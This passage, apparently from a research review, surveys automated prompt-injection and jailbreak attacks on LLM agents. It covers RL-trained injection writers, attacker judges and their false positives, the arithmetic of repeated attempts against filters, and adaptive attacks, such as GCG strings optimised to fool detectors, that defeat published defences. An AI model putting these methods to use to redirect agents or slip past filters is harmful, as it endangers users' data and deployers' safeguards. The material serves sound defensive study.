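| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenClaw | 22.9% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | OpenClaw | 17.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Simulated Reddit | 66.7% | 37.5% |

A single planted instruction that stated the harmful goal outright never worked on OpenClaw with any of the four models, so both programs did much better than a simple injection. Conartist's lead over MUZZLE is consistent, but its size is less certain. Conartist's developers adapted MUZZLE themselves, and the limit of three attempts cut short its search, which could run for six rounds in the original tests. With Qwen3.5-Plus, MUZZLE did better in two of the eleven OpenClaw scenarios. The Reddit result rests on small counts, 16 successes against 9.

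Another of their tests is more relevant to real attacks. Conartist had to rely on its stored strategies, without seeing the agent's trace or reasons for refusing, and the user's task differed from the one it had prepared for. Its success rate was 3.65% when the team changed the task's objective and 2.78% when they assigned a task at random. The test removed the trace and changed the task at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more.

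### Training a model to write injections

MUZZLE and Conartist give instructions to ready-made language models. Other attacks train the attacking model by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, the training program rewards those that work, and the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones. Most of the searching happens during training, and afterwards the model can write an injection for a new goal without starting a new search.

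*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, a method of this kind. For each goal, the attacking model writes eight injections. The program places each one in a tool's output and checks whether the target calls the intended tool with the correct parameters. A correct call earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so the email attacker's model would earn 0 if the target only promised to forward the invoices.

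The program then compares each reward, *R*ᵢ, with the others in its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation.

If one injection in eight succeeds, its *A* is about +2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. Training makes the successful wording more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every *A* is zero and the group provides no training signal.

This is a serious problem because well-defended agents rarely make exactly the call the attacker wants. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give a formula for how often a group is useful. If each injection succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that a group of *n* contains at least one success and one failure is

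1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ − *q*ⁿ.

For groups of eight, this is about 57% when *q* is 10%, but only 0.8% when *q* is 0.1%. When *q* is 0.1%, the model therefore learns nothing from more than 99% of the groups.

RL-Hammer deals with sparse rewards by training an attacker against an easy target and a robust one together, with partial reward for success on only one of them. When Wen and colleagues trained an attacker only on the small Llama 3.1 8B model, it had no success against GPT-4o. When they trained it on both models, its success rate against GPT-4o reached 98%. That figure comes from InjecAgent, a benchmark where the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. On AgentDojo, where the agent has many more tools, RL-Hammer reached 51% against GPT-4o, compared with 21% for the better of two fixed prompts.

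*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker against a single target but changes how the attacker learns. When successes are rare, it gives each one up to five times its usual weight. It also adds a bonus for variety if the attacker's injections become too alike. On AgentDojo, the attacker wrote ten injections per case, and a case counted as a success if any of them worked. It succeeded in 78% of cases against GPT-4o-mini and 38% against GPT-5-nano. The GPT-5-nano figure rose to 75% after the attacker trained on a wider range of agent tasks.

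*Learning to Inject* handles sparse rewards differently, using a separate model to compare each new injection with the best one so far and estimate which is more likely to work. This gives the attacker a signal even when every attempt fails, but the signal is only a model's estimate and may not match what the target would do.

The attackers earned no rewards against newer targets. *Climbing the Hill* trained RL-Hammer and PISmith directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and both attackers scored 0%. The paper then trained a PISmith attacker against GPT-5-nano, then Luna and finally Terra, checking before each move that the attacker already had some success against the next model. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose agent tasks are longer and more open-ended than AgentDojo's, the finished attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

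The order of the training targets made a large difference. An attacker that started with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano scored only 1.4% against Luna, and one that skipped Luna scored only 1.6% against Terra. The finished attacker, a small open model with four billion parameters, also scored 47.3% against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never trained on. A 0% score by one automated attacker is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, since a different training schedule may be enough to raise it.

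### Why trained attackers settle on one trick

When the reward is either 1 or 0, the attacking model gets the same reward for repeating a successful trick as for discovering a new one. Once it finds wording that works, training makes that wording more common. The injections in each group become more alike, so the model is less likely to discover anything else. Yin and colleagues call this entropy collapse, where entropy measures how varied the model's output is. When rewards are sparse, a few lucky successes can cause this collapse before the model has found a method that works widely.

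The tests used 13 sets of question-answering and document tasks. The target had no tools, and GPT-4o-mini judged success. Ordinary training reached an average success rate of 5% per attempt. The variety bonus alone raised this to 57%, and adding the extra weight for rare successes raised it to 87%.

RL-Hammer often settled on fixed opening and closing sentences that it could put around any goal. Wen and colleagues note that an attacker could reuse these sentences without the model. They also tried four ways of rewarding variety, but the model often raised its variety score by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in an RL-Hammer setting. A score for how well a fixed set of strategies explained the attacks rose from 0.797 to 0.860 over five phases of training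 without a variety reward.

Although a criminal may need only one reliable attack, a developer who wants to retrain an agent on the attacks found needs many different ones, because a thousand versions of the same attack are not much more useful than one.

### What each attacker can see

The programs differ in what information they have about the user's task and what feedback they get after each attempt. Both affect how well their success rates predict those of real attacks.

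| Attacker | What it knows about the user's task | What it sees after an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MUZZLE, while searching | The exact task | The full trace and the state of the site |
| Conartist, offline | The exact task | The full trace, including reasons for refusing |
| RL-Hammer, in training | Nothing beyond the attack goal | Whether the target made the right tool call |
| PISmith, in training | The user's request and the data around the injection | Whether the target's response achieved the goal |
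| Chat attacker | Everything, since he sets the task | The assistant's reply |
| Email attacker, during a real attack | Whatever he can guess | An outside effect, such as an email arriving, or nothing |

An attacker who chats with the assistant directly can use the ordinary search loop with few changes, because every prompt gets a reply. The reply may be wrong about what the assistant did, but the attacker can often check, for instance by looking in his own account's sent folder.

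The email attacker can see only the attack's outside effects. If the invoices arrive, he knows the whole attack worked. If the assistant visits a link he controls, he knows it read the message and acted on part of it. If nothing happens, he can't tell which step failed.

The attacker can learn more by rehearsing. If the company uses a commercial assistant, he can open his own account, send himself test messages and read the replies. If the agent runs on his computer, he can also record its exchanges with the language model, as MUZZLE does. But if the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, those exchanges never cross his network, so he sees only the replies and visible effects. His copy may also have different tools and instructions from the company's, and he still has to guess what the employee will ask.

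Red-teaming tools, which developers and researchers use to find weaknesses, often avoid these problems. MUZZLE and PISmith have the user's request in advance. RL-Hammer and PISmith receive a clear success-or-failure result for every training attempt. The email attacker could get such results only from a model or agent that he can query himself. When a benchmark counts success within ten attempts, the email attacker would need to send the same employee up to ten messages to have the same chances, and any of them might expose him.

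Developers can reasonably give a test attacker this extra information, since it exposes weaknesses sooner and a determined criminal may be able to get some of it. But the resulting success rates are for an attacker that is better informed than most real ones. Conartist had a 32% success rate on OpenClaw when it knew the task and could learn from the trace. Its rate was about 3% without the trace and on changed tasks, conditions closer to those the email attacker faces. If that rate held for email, a hundred messages to different employees would still produce about three successful attacks.

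## How attackers score responses, and how the scores go wrong

The email attacker knows his attack worked when the employee's assistant forwards the invoices to his inbox. The chat attacker who wants a convincing scam letter gets only text, and an automated attack can produce thousands of replies, more than anyone has time to read, so the attacker's judge scores them. The search uses these scores to choose what to try next, so the judge's mistakes affect the search as well as the final count. The reliability studies below all used replies from chat models without tools, and their error rates may not hold for judges that assess an agent's actions.

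### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge looks for a refusal phrase, such as "I can't help with that", and counts the attempt as a success if it finds none. GCG and other early attacks used this method. It takes almost no compute, but it doesn't check what the reply contains. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent and wrote a warning about poisoning instead. Phrase matching counted the warning as a successful jailbreak because it didn't open with a stock refusal.

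Many attackers instead give a language model a rubric, a set of scoring instructions. PAIR's judge, for example, scores each reply from 1 to 10. StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) uses more than one step. As Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, its judge first gives refusals a score of zero. It rates any other reply on how specific and how convincing it is, then combines the two ratings.

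A trained classifier learns from replies that people have labelled. HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the model's reply, and outputs yes or no. GPTFuzz uses a smaller model of the same type.

A direct check tests for the effect of the attack, regardless of what the reply says. A tester can read the mail server's log to see whether the assistant sent the file, or try the password on the login page. AgentDojo and the tests of Conartist both work this way.

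### Why most claimed successes can be false

A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge marks as a success. A false negative is a success that it marks as a failure. The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of attempts marked successful that actually succeeded.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 20 are harmful. The judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 5% of the harmless ones.

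| | Flagged as a success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not harmful | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged replies are real successes, which gives a PPV of 27%. The judge nevertheless classifies 95% of all replies correctly. A useless judge that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when successes are rare.

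In symbols, if *q* is the share of replies that are truly harmful, α_A is the judge's false-positive rate and β_A is its false-negative rate, then

PPV = *q*(1 − β_A) / [*q*(1 − β_A) + (1 − *q*)α_A].

Catching all 20 harmful replies would raise the PPV only to 29%, but cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. The PPV also depends on how often the target gives harmful replies. If 200 of the 1,000 replies were harmful, the original judge would have a PPV of 82%.

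How much this matters depends on *K*, the number of flagged replies the attacker can check. If he picks them at random, one check has a 27% chance of finding a real success, and three checks have about a 60% chance of finding at least one.

A filter around the target lowers the PPV further. Soosahabi and Namsani extend the formula by multiplying the harmful share by β_D, the filter's miss rate, and the harmless share by 1 − α_D, where α_D is the rate at which it blocks harmless replies. If a filter blocked 95% of the harmful replies in the example and no harmless ones, about one harmful reply would get through along with all 49 false positives, and the PPV would be below 2%.

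### Judges compared with human raters

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 replies from HarmBench, each labelled by majority vote among three people. HarmBench's own classifier flagged 97% of the harmful replies, and 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful. The other three judges were small language models, each given a short rubric. They flagged only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful replies, though 81% to 94% of the replies they flagged were harmful. Gao didn't tune the rubric, so better instructions might have helped.

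The classifier's precision would be lower than 84% in most attacks, because about 45% of the replies in this set were harmful, a higher share than in most attacks. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. With the same error rates and only 2% of replies harmful, as in the worked example, its precision would be about 11%.

Mu compared six ways of judging replies on two human-labelled sets, using the same 27-billion-parameter model for every method that needed a language model. On 400 replies that included refusals, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. The best method, JADES, agreed 92.3% of the time and wrongly marked 5.8% of failed attacks as successful. It breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each.

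The second set had 330 replies and no refusals, so the judges had to distinguish real answers from ones that only looked helpful. A judge that gave one overall verdict was right 85.5% of the time, but only 55 of the 85 replies it flagged were real successes, a precision of 64.7%. JADES and StrongREJECT were more accurate, at 95.2% and 93.0%. The two sets came from the teams behind JADES and another of the six methods, whose labels may reflect their own ideas of success.

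Davis and colleagues got much worse results from StrongREJECT's rubric when they gave it to models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of successes caught, was between 0.21 and 0.35 on two human-labelled sets, compared with at least 0.85 in Mu's tests. The small models often gave partial credit to plain refusals. The studies also used different replies and may have used different cut-offs for success, but the rubric alone doesn't guarantee a reliable judge.

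Davis and colleagues propose a stricter method. One model call reconstructs the request from the reply alone, and another writes five decoy requests similar to the original. The judge then compares the reconstruction with each decoy, and the reply counts as a success only if the reconstruction matches the original request better than most of the decoys do. This method almost never mistook a refusal for a success, but it missed many real successes. An attacker who used it would waste fewer checks on failures but throw away more working prompts. He would also need at least seven model calls per reply.

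Human reviewers don't always agree either. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers rated the same 40 replies. Their reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether a reply legitimised the harm and 0.63 for whether it enabled it. In *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts agreed on 93.4% of 700 replies, while three large language models agreed with one expert or the other on 88.5% to 97.1%. That is the best result here for language-model judges, and it suggests that a capable one can come close to a human rater. But high agreement is easier to reach when many of the replies are obvious refusals.

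### Tone, format and empty answers

Many jailbreaks wrap a request in a story or a history lesson, and the reply usually keeps that form. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows that this can make judges' scores very unreliable. Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine kinds of wrapper, collected one model's 900 replies, and had eight judges sort them into refusals, evasions, successes and gibberish. The share marked successful ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge.

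The three judges with 8 or 9 billion parameters counted the fewest successes, mostly because they labelled harmful answers as evasions. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 26 successes among the replies to requests framed as fiction. Two of the small judges labelled none of these as successes, while gpt-oss-20b labelled all 26 correctly. On 900 replies from a second model, one small judge found no successes but still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the replies, because most were clear refusals.

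Bin Safi had no definitive labels for the full sets, so the spread alone doesn't prove which judges were right. But in a small human check, volunteers' labels implied success rates of 27% and 28% on the two sets, higher than the reference judge's figures, so the small judges were probably missing real successes. An attacker who uses a small judge to save money may discard prompts that worked.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, isolated the effect of style on four judges. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labels barely changed. HarmBench's classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form (6 replies) and 36% when they were rewritten as stories (18 replies). Llama Guard didn't miss more of the harmful replies as stories, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the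 harmless stories, up from 12% of the originals. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

More explicit instructions may not fix these errors. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 LLM judges could learn from new information but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as unsafe.

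Judges also sometimes mark a failed attack as a success because the reply sounds willing, even though it contains nothing useful. Researchers call this an empty jailbreak, and Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to catch it. Davis and colleagues describe a model that was asked how to mine cryptocurrency secretly on hacked devices. It began with "Certainly" but then explained how to investigate a compromised wallet, and a language-model judge marked the reply as a success.

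Judging whether detailed instructions would work is harder. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted a technical reply as a success only if it was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess. Its three-part automatic judge agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 replies, but missed 33% of the real biology jailbreaks and 11.4% of the cyber ones. Its human raters didn't test whether the instructions worked. Some studies use a looser standard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the model complied, so a reply could count as harmful even if its code would not run.

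### How a search collects false positives

An attack program keeps generating replies until one scores well, rather than scoring a random sample, so the judge has many chances to make a mistake. If every attempt fails and the judge wrongly marks 5% of failures as successes, the chance of at least one false positive in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Schwinn and colleagues examined replies that had already passed through this kind of selection. They ran several attacks on four open models and kept only the replies that StrongREJECT's trained scorer marked as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of them. Other judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, were on average only slightly better than chance at telling the real successes from the false ones. This suggests that a second judge may add little when an attacker uses it to recheck the first judge's successes.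 The result is consistent with the higher accuracies in other studies, because the selection had removed most of the easy cases.

The same study found that false positives had inflated the success rates of several attacks. Best-of-N was especially prone to this. It makes small random changes to a request, up to 10,000 times in these tests, and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

Soosahabi and Namsani ran complete attacks with PAIR, GPTFuzz and AutoDAN-Turbo against two target models. Across these runs, only 41 of the 84 claimed successes were real.

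The judge can also change the course of the search. Davis and colleagues ran PAIR against one chat model with each of three small models as the judge, and reported success rates of 8%, 68% and 84% with a plain rubric. Each figure came from a separate run, so the differences reflect both miscounted results and searches that took different directions. Gong and colleagues use this dependence as a defence, rewriting replies to shift the judge's scores. Other defenders deliberately try to cause false positives.

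### Confirming an effect without a judge

Whether an attacker needs a fallible judge depends largely on what he wants.

| Goal | What the attacker can check | Need for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Have invoices forwarded | His own inbox | None |
| Receive a payment | His own account | None |
| Get a working password | The login page, if it allows enough tries | Only to choose which passwords to try |
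| Extract the system prompt | The reply, which the model may have invented | High |
| Get harmful instructions | The reply, unless he is willing to try them | High |
| Delete a file inside the company | Often nothing, unless he can see the assistant's reply | High, if there is a reply to read |

When attempts are easy to check, *K* can be as large as *N*, so the attacker can test every attempt and the judge's PPV no longer limits him. Soosahabi and Namsani accept that misdirection may not work against an attacker who can directly confirm, for example, that he has obtained a key. If the assistant falsely replies that it sent the invoices, it may fool a judge, but the email attacker can see that they aren't in his inbox. To stop him, the defender has to prevent the assistant from sending them.

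Direct checks also have limits, because an empty inbox doesn't show the attacker which wording came closest to working. He may therefore still use a judge to score attempts while rehearsing on his own copy of the assistant. Misleading replies could slow the rehearsal if the vendor's defence also protects that copy, but they couldn't fake the final result.

Soosahabi and Namsani argue that attackers will often need a model to judge whether an attack on an agent succeeded, because harmful actions can take so many forms. This is plausible for goals such as slanting a summary, where success is open to interpretation. It is less convincing for theft or payment, where the attacker can usually see whether he has received anything. Soosahabi and Namsani don't measure how often real attackers can check this.

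## Why detecting and blocking weakens under repeated attempts

Most deployed defences look for signs of an attack and refuse the request, remove the text or end the conversation. This approach, called detect-and-block, stops many single attempts. But an attacker who fails can usually try again, and may need only one attempt to get through. Soosahabi and Namsani tested their mathematical version of this argument on chat models, while the largest tests of working filters used agents with tools.

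### Filters on input, output and actions

An input filter checks text before it reaches the main model. PromptGuard, from Meta, is a small classifier trained on harmless prompts and known jailbreaks and injections. For the email assistant, it would scan each incoming message and flag any that looked like an attack.

An output filter checks the model's reply before anyone else sees it. Llama Guard, for example, can classify a reply as safe or unsafe, and the surrounding software replaces an unsafe reply with a refusal. This could catch the chat attacker's scam letter, but it is poorly suited to stopping the email attacker, because an email with last month's invoices attached contains no unsafe text.

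*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on tool calls that tries to work out whether an agent's proposed action comes from the user's request or from text the agent has read. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages and the agent, after reading them, proposes to forward the invoices. AgentSentry holds the call and restores the agent's state from just after the messages arrived. It then compares up to four versions of that step without carrying out any action.

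| Request | Data | What AgentSentry looks for |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | Original | The action the agent proposes |
| A fixed audit question | Original | Any words that give the agent orders, and the action they call for |
| The user's | The same, without those words | Whether the agent still proposes its first action |
| The audit question | The same, without those words | Whether the planted action has disappeared |

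AgentSentry raises an alarm if removing the suspicious words makes both the proposed call and the planted action disappear. It treats two calls as the same only if the tool and every setting match. It also tracks the results over three steps, because the agent may not act on an instruction in its input right away. After an alarm, the agent continues with the cleaned messages, so the user may still get the summary.

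In tests on AgentDojo, AgentSentry defended agents running GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max. Each agent faced 949 attacks from three fixed families, and none succeeded. Without a defence, the average success rate was between 26% and 39%. With a sample this large, a true success rate above about 0.4% is unlikely, but only for attacks like these, which nobody had adjusted to get past AgentSentry.

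### False alarms and other costs

AgentSentry intervened wrongly in about 2% to 5% of 97 ordinary tasks, depending on the model. In the same tests, an input filter similar in design to PromptGuard intervened wrongly in 61% to 65% of tasks. At those rates, an assistant handling 1,000 ordinary tasks a day would have roughly 20 to 50 needless interventions with AgentSentry and more than 600 with the input filter.

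A correct alarm can also keep the agent from finishing the user's task. Zhang and colleagues ran 560 attacked office tasks on a version of AgentSentry that stopped work at each alarm. It still blocked every attack, but the agent safely completed only 55% of tasks, compared with 92% when AgentSentry let it continue with cleaned data. AgentSentry's reruns, however, raised the average wait on ordinary tasks from 17 to 38 seconds and made the agent use two and a half times as many tokens.

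Developers can usually catch more attacks by making a filter more sensitive, but it will also interrupt more legitimate work. Soosahabi and Namsani therefore assume that a developer sets a tolerable false-alarm rate and accepts the resulting miss rate, which repeated attacks exploit.

### What an attacker learns from a refusal

Refusals tend to use predictable wording, which makes the attacker's judge more reliable. The judge can recognise a stock refusal much more easily than an empty answer, so a filter that replaces every detected answer with the same apology makes each blocked attempt easy to classify. The wording may also help the attacker identify the target model, and AutoDAN-Turbo uses it to choose the next strategy.

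But a plain refusal doesn't show how close the prompt came to working. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack program that receives only success or failure as feedback is searching almost at random. They gave their own program the target's full output and a score from 1 to 10. When they attacked filters, they also gave it the filter's confidence score, which few real attackers would have.

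The email attacker normally doesn't see refusals, so they help him only if he can test his attacks on an assistant with the same filter.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Soosahabi and Namsani's argument starts with the chance that the judge marks one attempt as a success. In the symbols used earlier, *q* is the chance of a harmful reply from the undefended model, β is a miss rate and α a false-positive rate, with D for the filter and A for the attacker's judge. Then

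P(marked as a success) = *q*β_D(1 − β_A) + (1 − *q*)(1 − α_D)α_A.

The first term covers real successes and the second covers false positives. Blocked replies add nothing under the model's assumption that the judge always recognises a refusal.

For the defender's worst case, Soosahabi and Namsani set *q* = 1, so every prompt would work on the undefended model. The second term disappears, and every reply the judge accepts is a real success. Each attempt then succeeds with probability β_D(1 − β_A). If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

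1 − (1 − β_D(1 − β_A))ᴺ.

The earlier example of a single replayed prompt used miss rates of 5% for the filter and 10% for the judge, which give each attempt a 4.5% chance of success. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 99% of the time. The table shows how a better filter changes this if the judge's miss rate stays at 10%.

| Filter's miss rate | Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 99% chance |
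|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 37% | 99% | About 100 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 60% | About 510 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% | About 5,100 |

Cutting a detector's miss rate by a factor of ten means an attacker needs about ten times as many prompts to succeed. This slows the attack, but as long as the miss rate is above zero, enough attempts will bring the chance that at least one gets through as close to 100% as the attacker likes. This works even if the attacker learns nothing from each refusal and just tries again.

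Attempts in a real search aren't independent, because the program builds each prompt on earlier ones. Soosahabi and Namsani assume only that, until the judge accepts a reply, each new attempt has at least a fixed chance, ε > 0, of producing one it will accept. They show that the chance of all *N* attempts failing is then at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows.

This condition fails when the attacker runs out of ideas. If the chance of success starts at 5% and halves with each attempt, the overall chance of success stays below 10%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

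### How far the limit applies

Much of the result depends on setting *q* to 1. For lower values, Soosahabi and Namsani give a more general bound for each cycle:

ASR ≤ P(the judge accepts at least one reply) × [1 − (1 − PPV)ᴷ].

Here PPV is the share of accepted replies that are real successes, and *K* is the number of accepted replies the attacker can check. In the earlier example, where 2% of replies were harmful and a filter blocked 95% of those, the PPV was below 2%. An attacker with one check per cycle would therefore succeed in fewer than 2% of cycles, even with a million prompts in each. To do better, the attacker needs prompts that work more often, a better judge or more checks.

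Attack programs are designed to find prompts that work more often, so *q* may rise during a search. The email attacker can also get around the limit on checks by looking in his inbox after every attempt. Suppose one in five of his injections would work without a filter, and the filter misses 5% of those. Each message then has a 1% chance of working, and 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The formula doesn't account for any limit a company sets on attempts.

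A filter's average miss rate doesn't show how its misses are spread across an attacker's goals. A filter might miss 5% of attempts at every goal, which would let a persistent attacker achieve almost all of them. Another might miss every attempt at one goal in twenty and block every attempt at the rest. Its average miss rate would also be 5%, but repeated attempts would not help the attacker achieve any more goals.

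Soosahabi and Namsani used chat replies to estimate how high the bound could be. A version of Llama 3 with its refusals suppressed answered 500 AdvBench requests, and the researchers edited the answers that were not clearly harmful. Six judges scored each answer ten times. The researchers used five of the judges as filters and all six as the attacker's judge, which gave 30 pairings. With the estimated error rates and *N* = 100, the formula gave a bound above 0.9 in 16 pairings. The filter with the lowest average miss rate, 1.1%, still had bounds between 0.41 and 0.54.

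The lowest bound, 0.001, came from using Llama Guard as both filter and judge. This is expected, because a judge identical to the filter would tend to reject any harmful reply that the filter had passed as harmless. The attacker could avoid this problem by choosing another judge, since the other five all gave bounds of at least 0.947 with Llama Guard as the filter.

The complete attacks described earlier had much lower success rates than these calculated bounds, with verified rates of 6% to 20% when Llama Guard blocked harmful replies. In the simulation, Llama Guard missed an average of 6.9% of harmful answers and GPTFuzz's judge missed 20.6%. With those averages, the worst-case formula gives GPTFuzz about a 94% chance of success within 50 attempts, but its actual success rate was 20%.

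GPTFuzz stopped on a false positive in about a quarter of its runs, which explains part of the gap. In more than half, it used its whole budget without finding anything its judge classified as a success. The altered Llama 3 usually answered harmful requests, so its own refusals probably weren't the main obstacle. Llama Guard may have repeatedly caught the same kinds of answer, in which case later attempts were less likely to succeed than the formula assumes.

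### Eight defences against an attacker with full access

Tests on real defences show how much an attacker can gain by adapting. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues attacked two small agents, built on Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, in 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's output called the attacker's tools.

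The eight defences included three detectors: a trained classifier, a language model that answered yes or no, and a filter for text with unusual word sequences. Four changed the agent's input by adding a warning, marking where the data began and ended, repeating the user's request after the data, or paraphrasing the data. The last retrained the agent on failed attacks.

The attacker had white-box access to both agent and defence. For most defences, he used GCG to find a string of about 20 tokens to attach to the injected instruction. Against the classifier and the yes-or-no detector, the string had to do two jobs, so the program minimised

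*L* = α*L*(attack) + (1 − α)*L*(detection).

The attack loss falls as the agent becomes more likely to start the attacker's tool call, and the detection loss falls as the detector becomes more likely to classify the text as safe. With α at 0.5, the two losses have equal weight. When the agent and detector split text into different tokens, the program alternated between reducing one loss and reducing the other. Most searches ran for 500 to 1,000 steps, and each string took about half an hour to generate on one graphics processor.

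Every defence failed in more than half of the cases. The classifier flagged 61% of the original injections, but after the attack adapted, it flagged only 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. The filter for unusual text caught 65% of ordinary GCG strings, which look like gibberish. When Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that produces more readable text, their success rate against this filter on the Vicuna agent rose from 24% to 76%.

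The optimised strings also made the injections stronger. Plain injections had worked on the undefended Llama agent in only 9% of cases, so the rates above 50% reflect better attacks as well as weak defences. The strings worked less well on AgentDojo, where the agent reads much longer texts. In 16 cases there with the Llama agent, they succeeded 56% of the time with no defence, 44% with the warning and 31% with the yes-or-no detector.

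Few attackers could repeat this on a commercial assistant, because they wouldn't have the weights of its model or detector. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone and did not measure how much it disrupted ordinary tasks.

### Twelve defences against several kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, eight of them on agents in AgentDojo. They set generous budgets to test whether each defence could be beaten at all. For most of the agent tests, they used an automated search that needs no access to model weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new injections based on earlier attempts, another model scored the results, and the program kept a varied collection of the best. The search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 combinations of user task and attack goal. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that only exploited faults in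 the scoring.

The table gives results for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template, and the median includes only successful searches.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR of the fixed attack | ASR of the search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
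| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI's detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (repeats the run with a different request) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard interfered little with ordinary tasks but stopped few attacks. PIGuard was the most resistant to attack, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Many successful injections presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task, so it would be hard for a filter to catch them without also flagging legitimate messages.

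MELON checks whether the agent makes the same tool calls when it has only been asked to summarise the data. If it does, the data probably triggered those calls. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON in 76% of cases without any information about how MELON works. When the attacking model had MELON's paper and code, it quickly found injections that took effect only during the real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

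Results from a fixed attack can be misleading. On GPT-5 Mini, the standard template never worked, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. PIGuard lowered that rate to 49% and Spotlighting to 47%. Combining GPT-5 Mini with some defences therefore gave more protection than the Gemini results suggest, but far less than the fixed attack implied.

In these results, most searches made little progress after 100 to 200 queries, whereas Soosahabi and Namsani assume that a search never stalls. Against PIGuard on Gemini, half of the successful searches needed at most 46 queries, yet 29% of cases were still unsolved after 800. If every case had been equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, almost none would have remained unsolved. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied widely between runs, so an attacker who restarted the search several times would probably solve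 more cases.

They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both people and the search attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario while the search ran once. Among participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

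Four of the twelve defences were tested on models that don't use tools. On harmful chat requests from HarmBench, a trained attacking model beat a protective system prompt called RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers, a method of retraining the model, 100% of the time. It also defeated StruQ and Data Sentinel, which protect models that process outside text. The attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each example.

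The study's results show that filters and warnings are weak against a persistent search for a successful attack. The study left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside data, because most of the chosen attacks could not succeed against them. The models in the study are also from 2025 or earlier.

### A newer check under adaptive attack

Zhang and colleagues retested MELON in 2026 alongside AgentSentry, using fixed attacks, and on average only 1% to 2% of the attacks on MELON succeeded. Given how MELON fared against the search, AgentSentry's perfect score against the same fixed attacks is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts.

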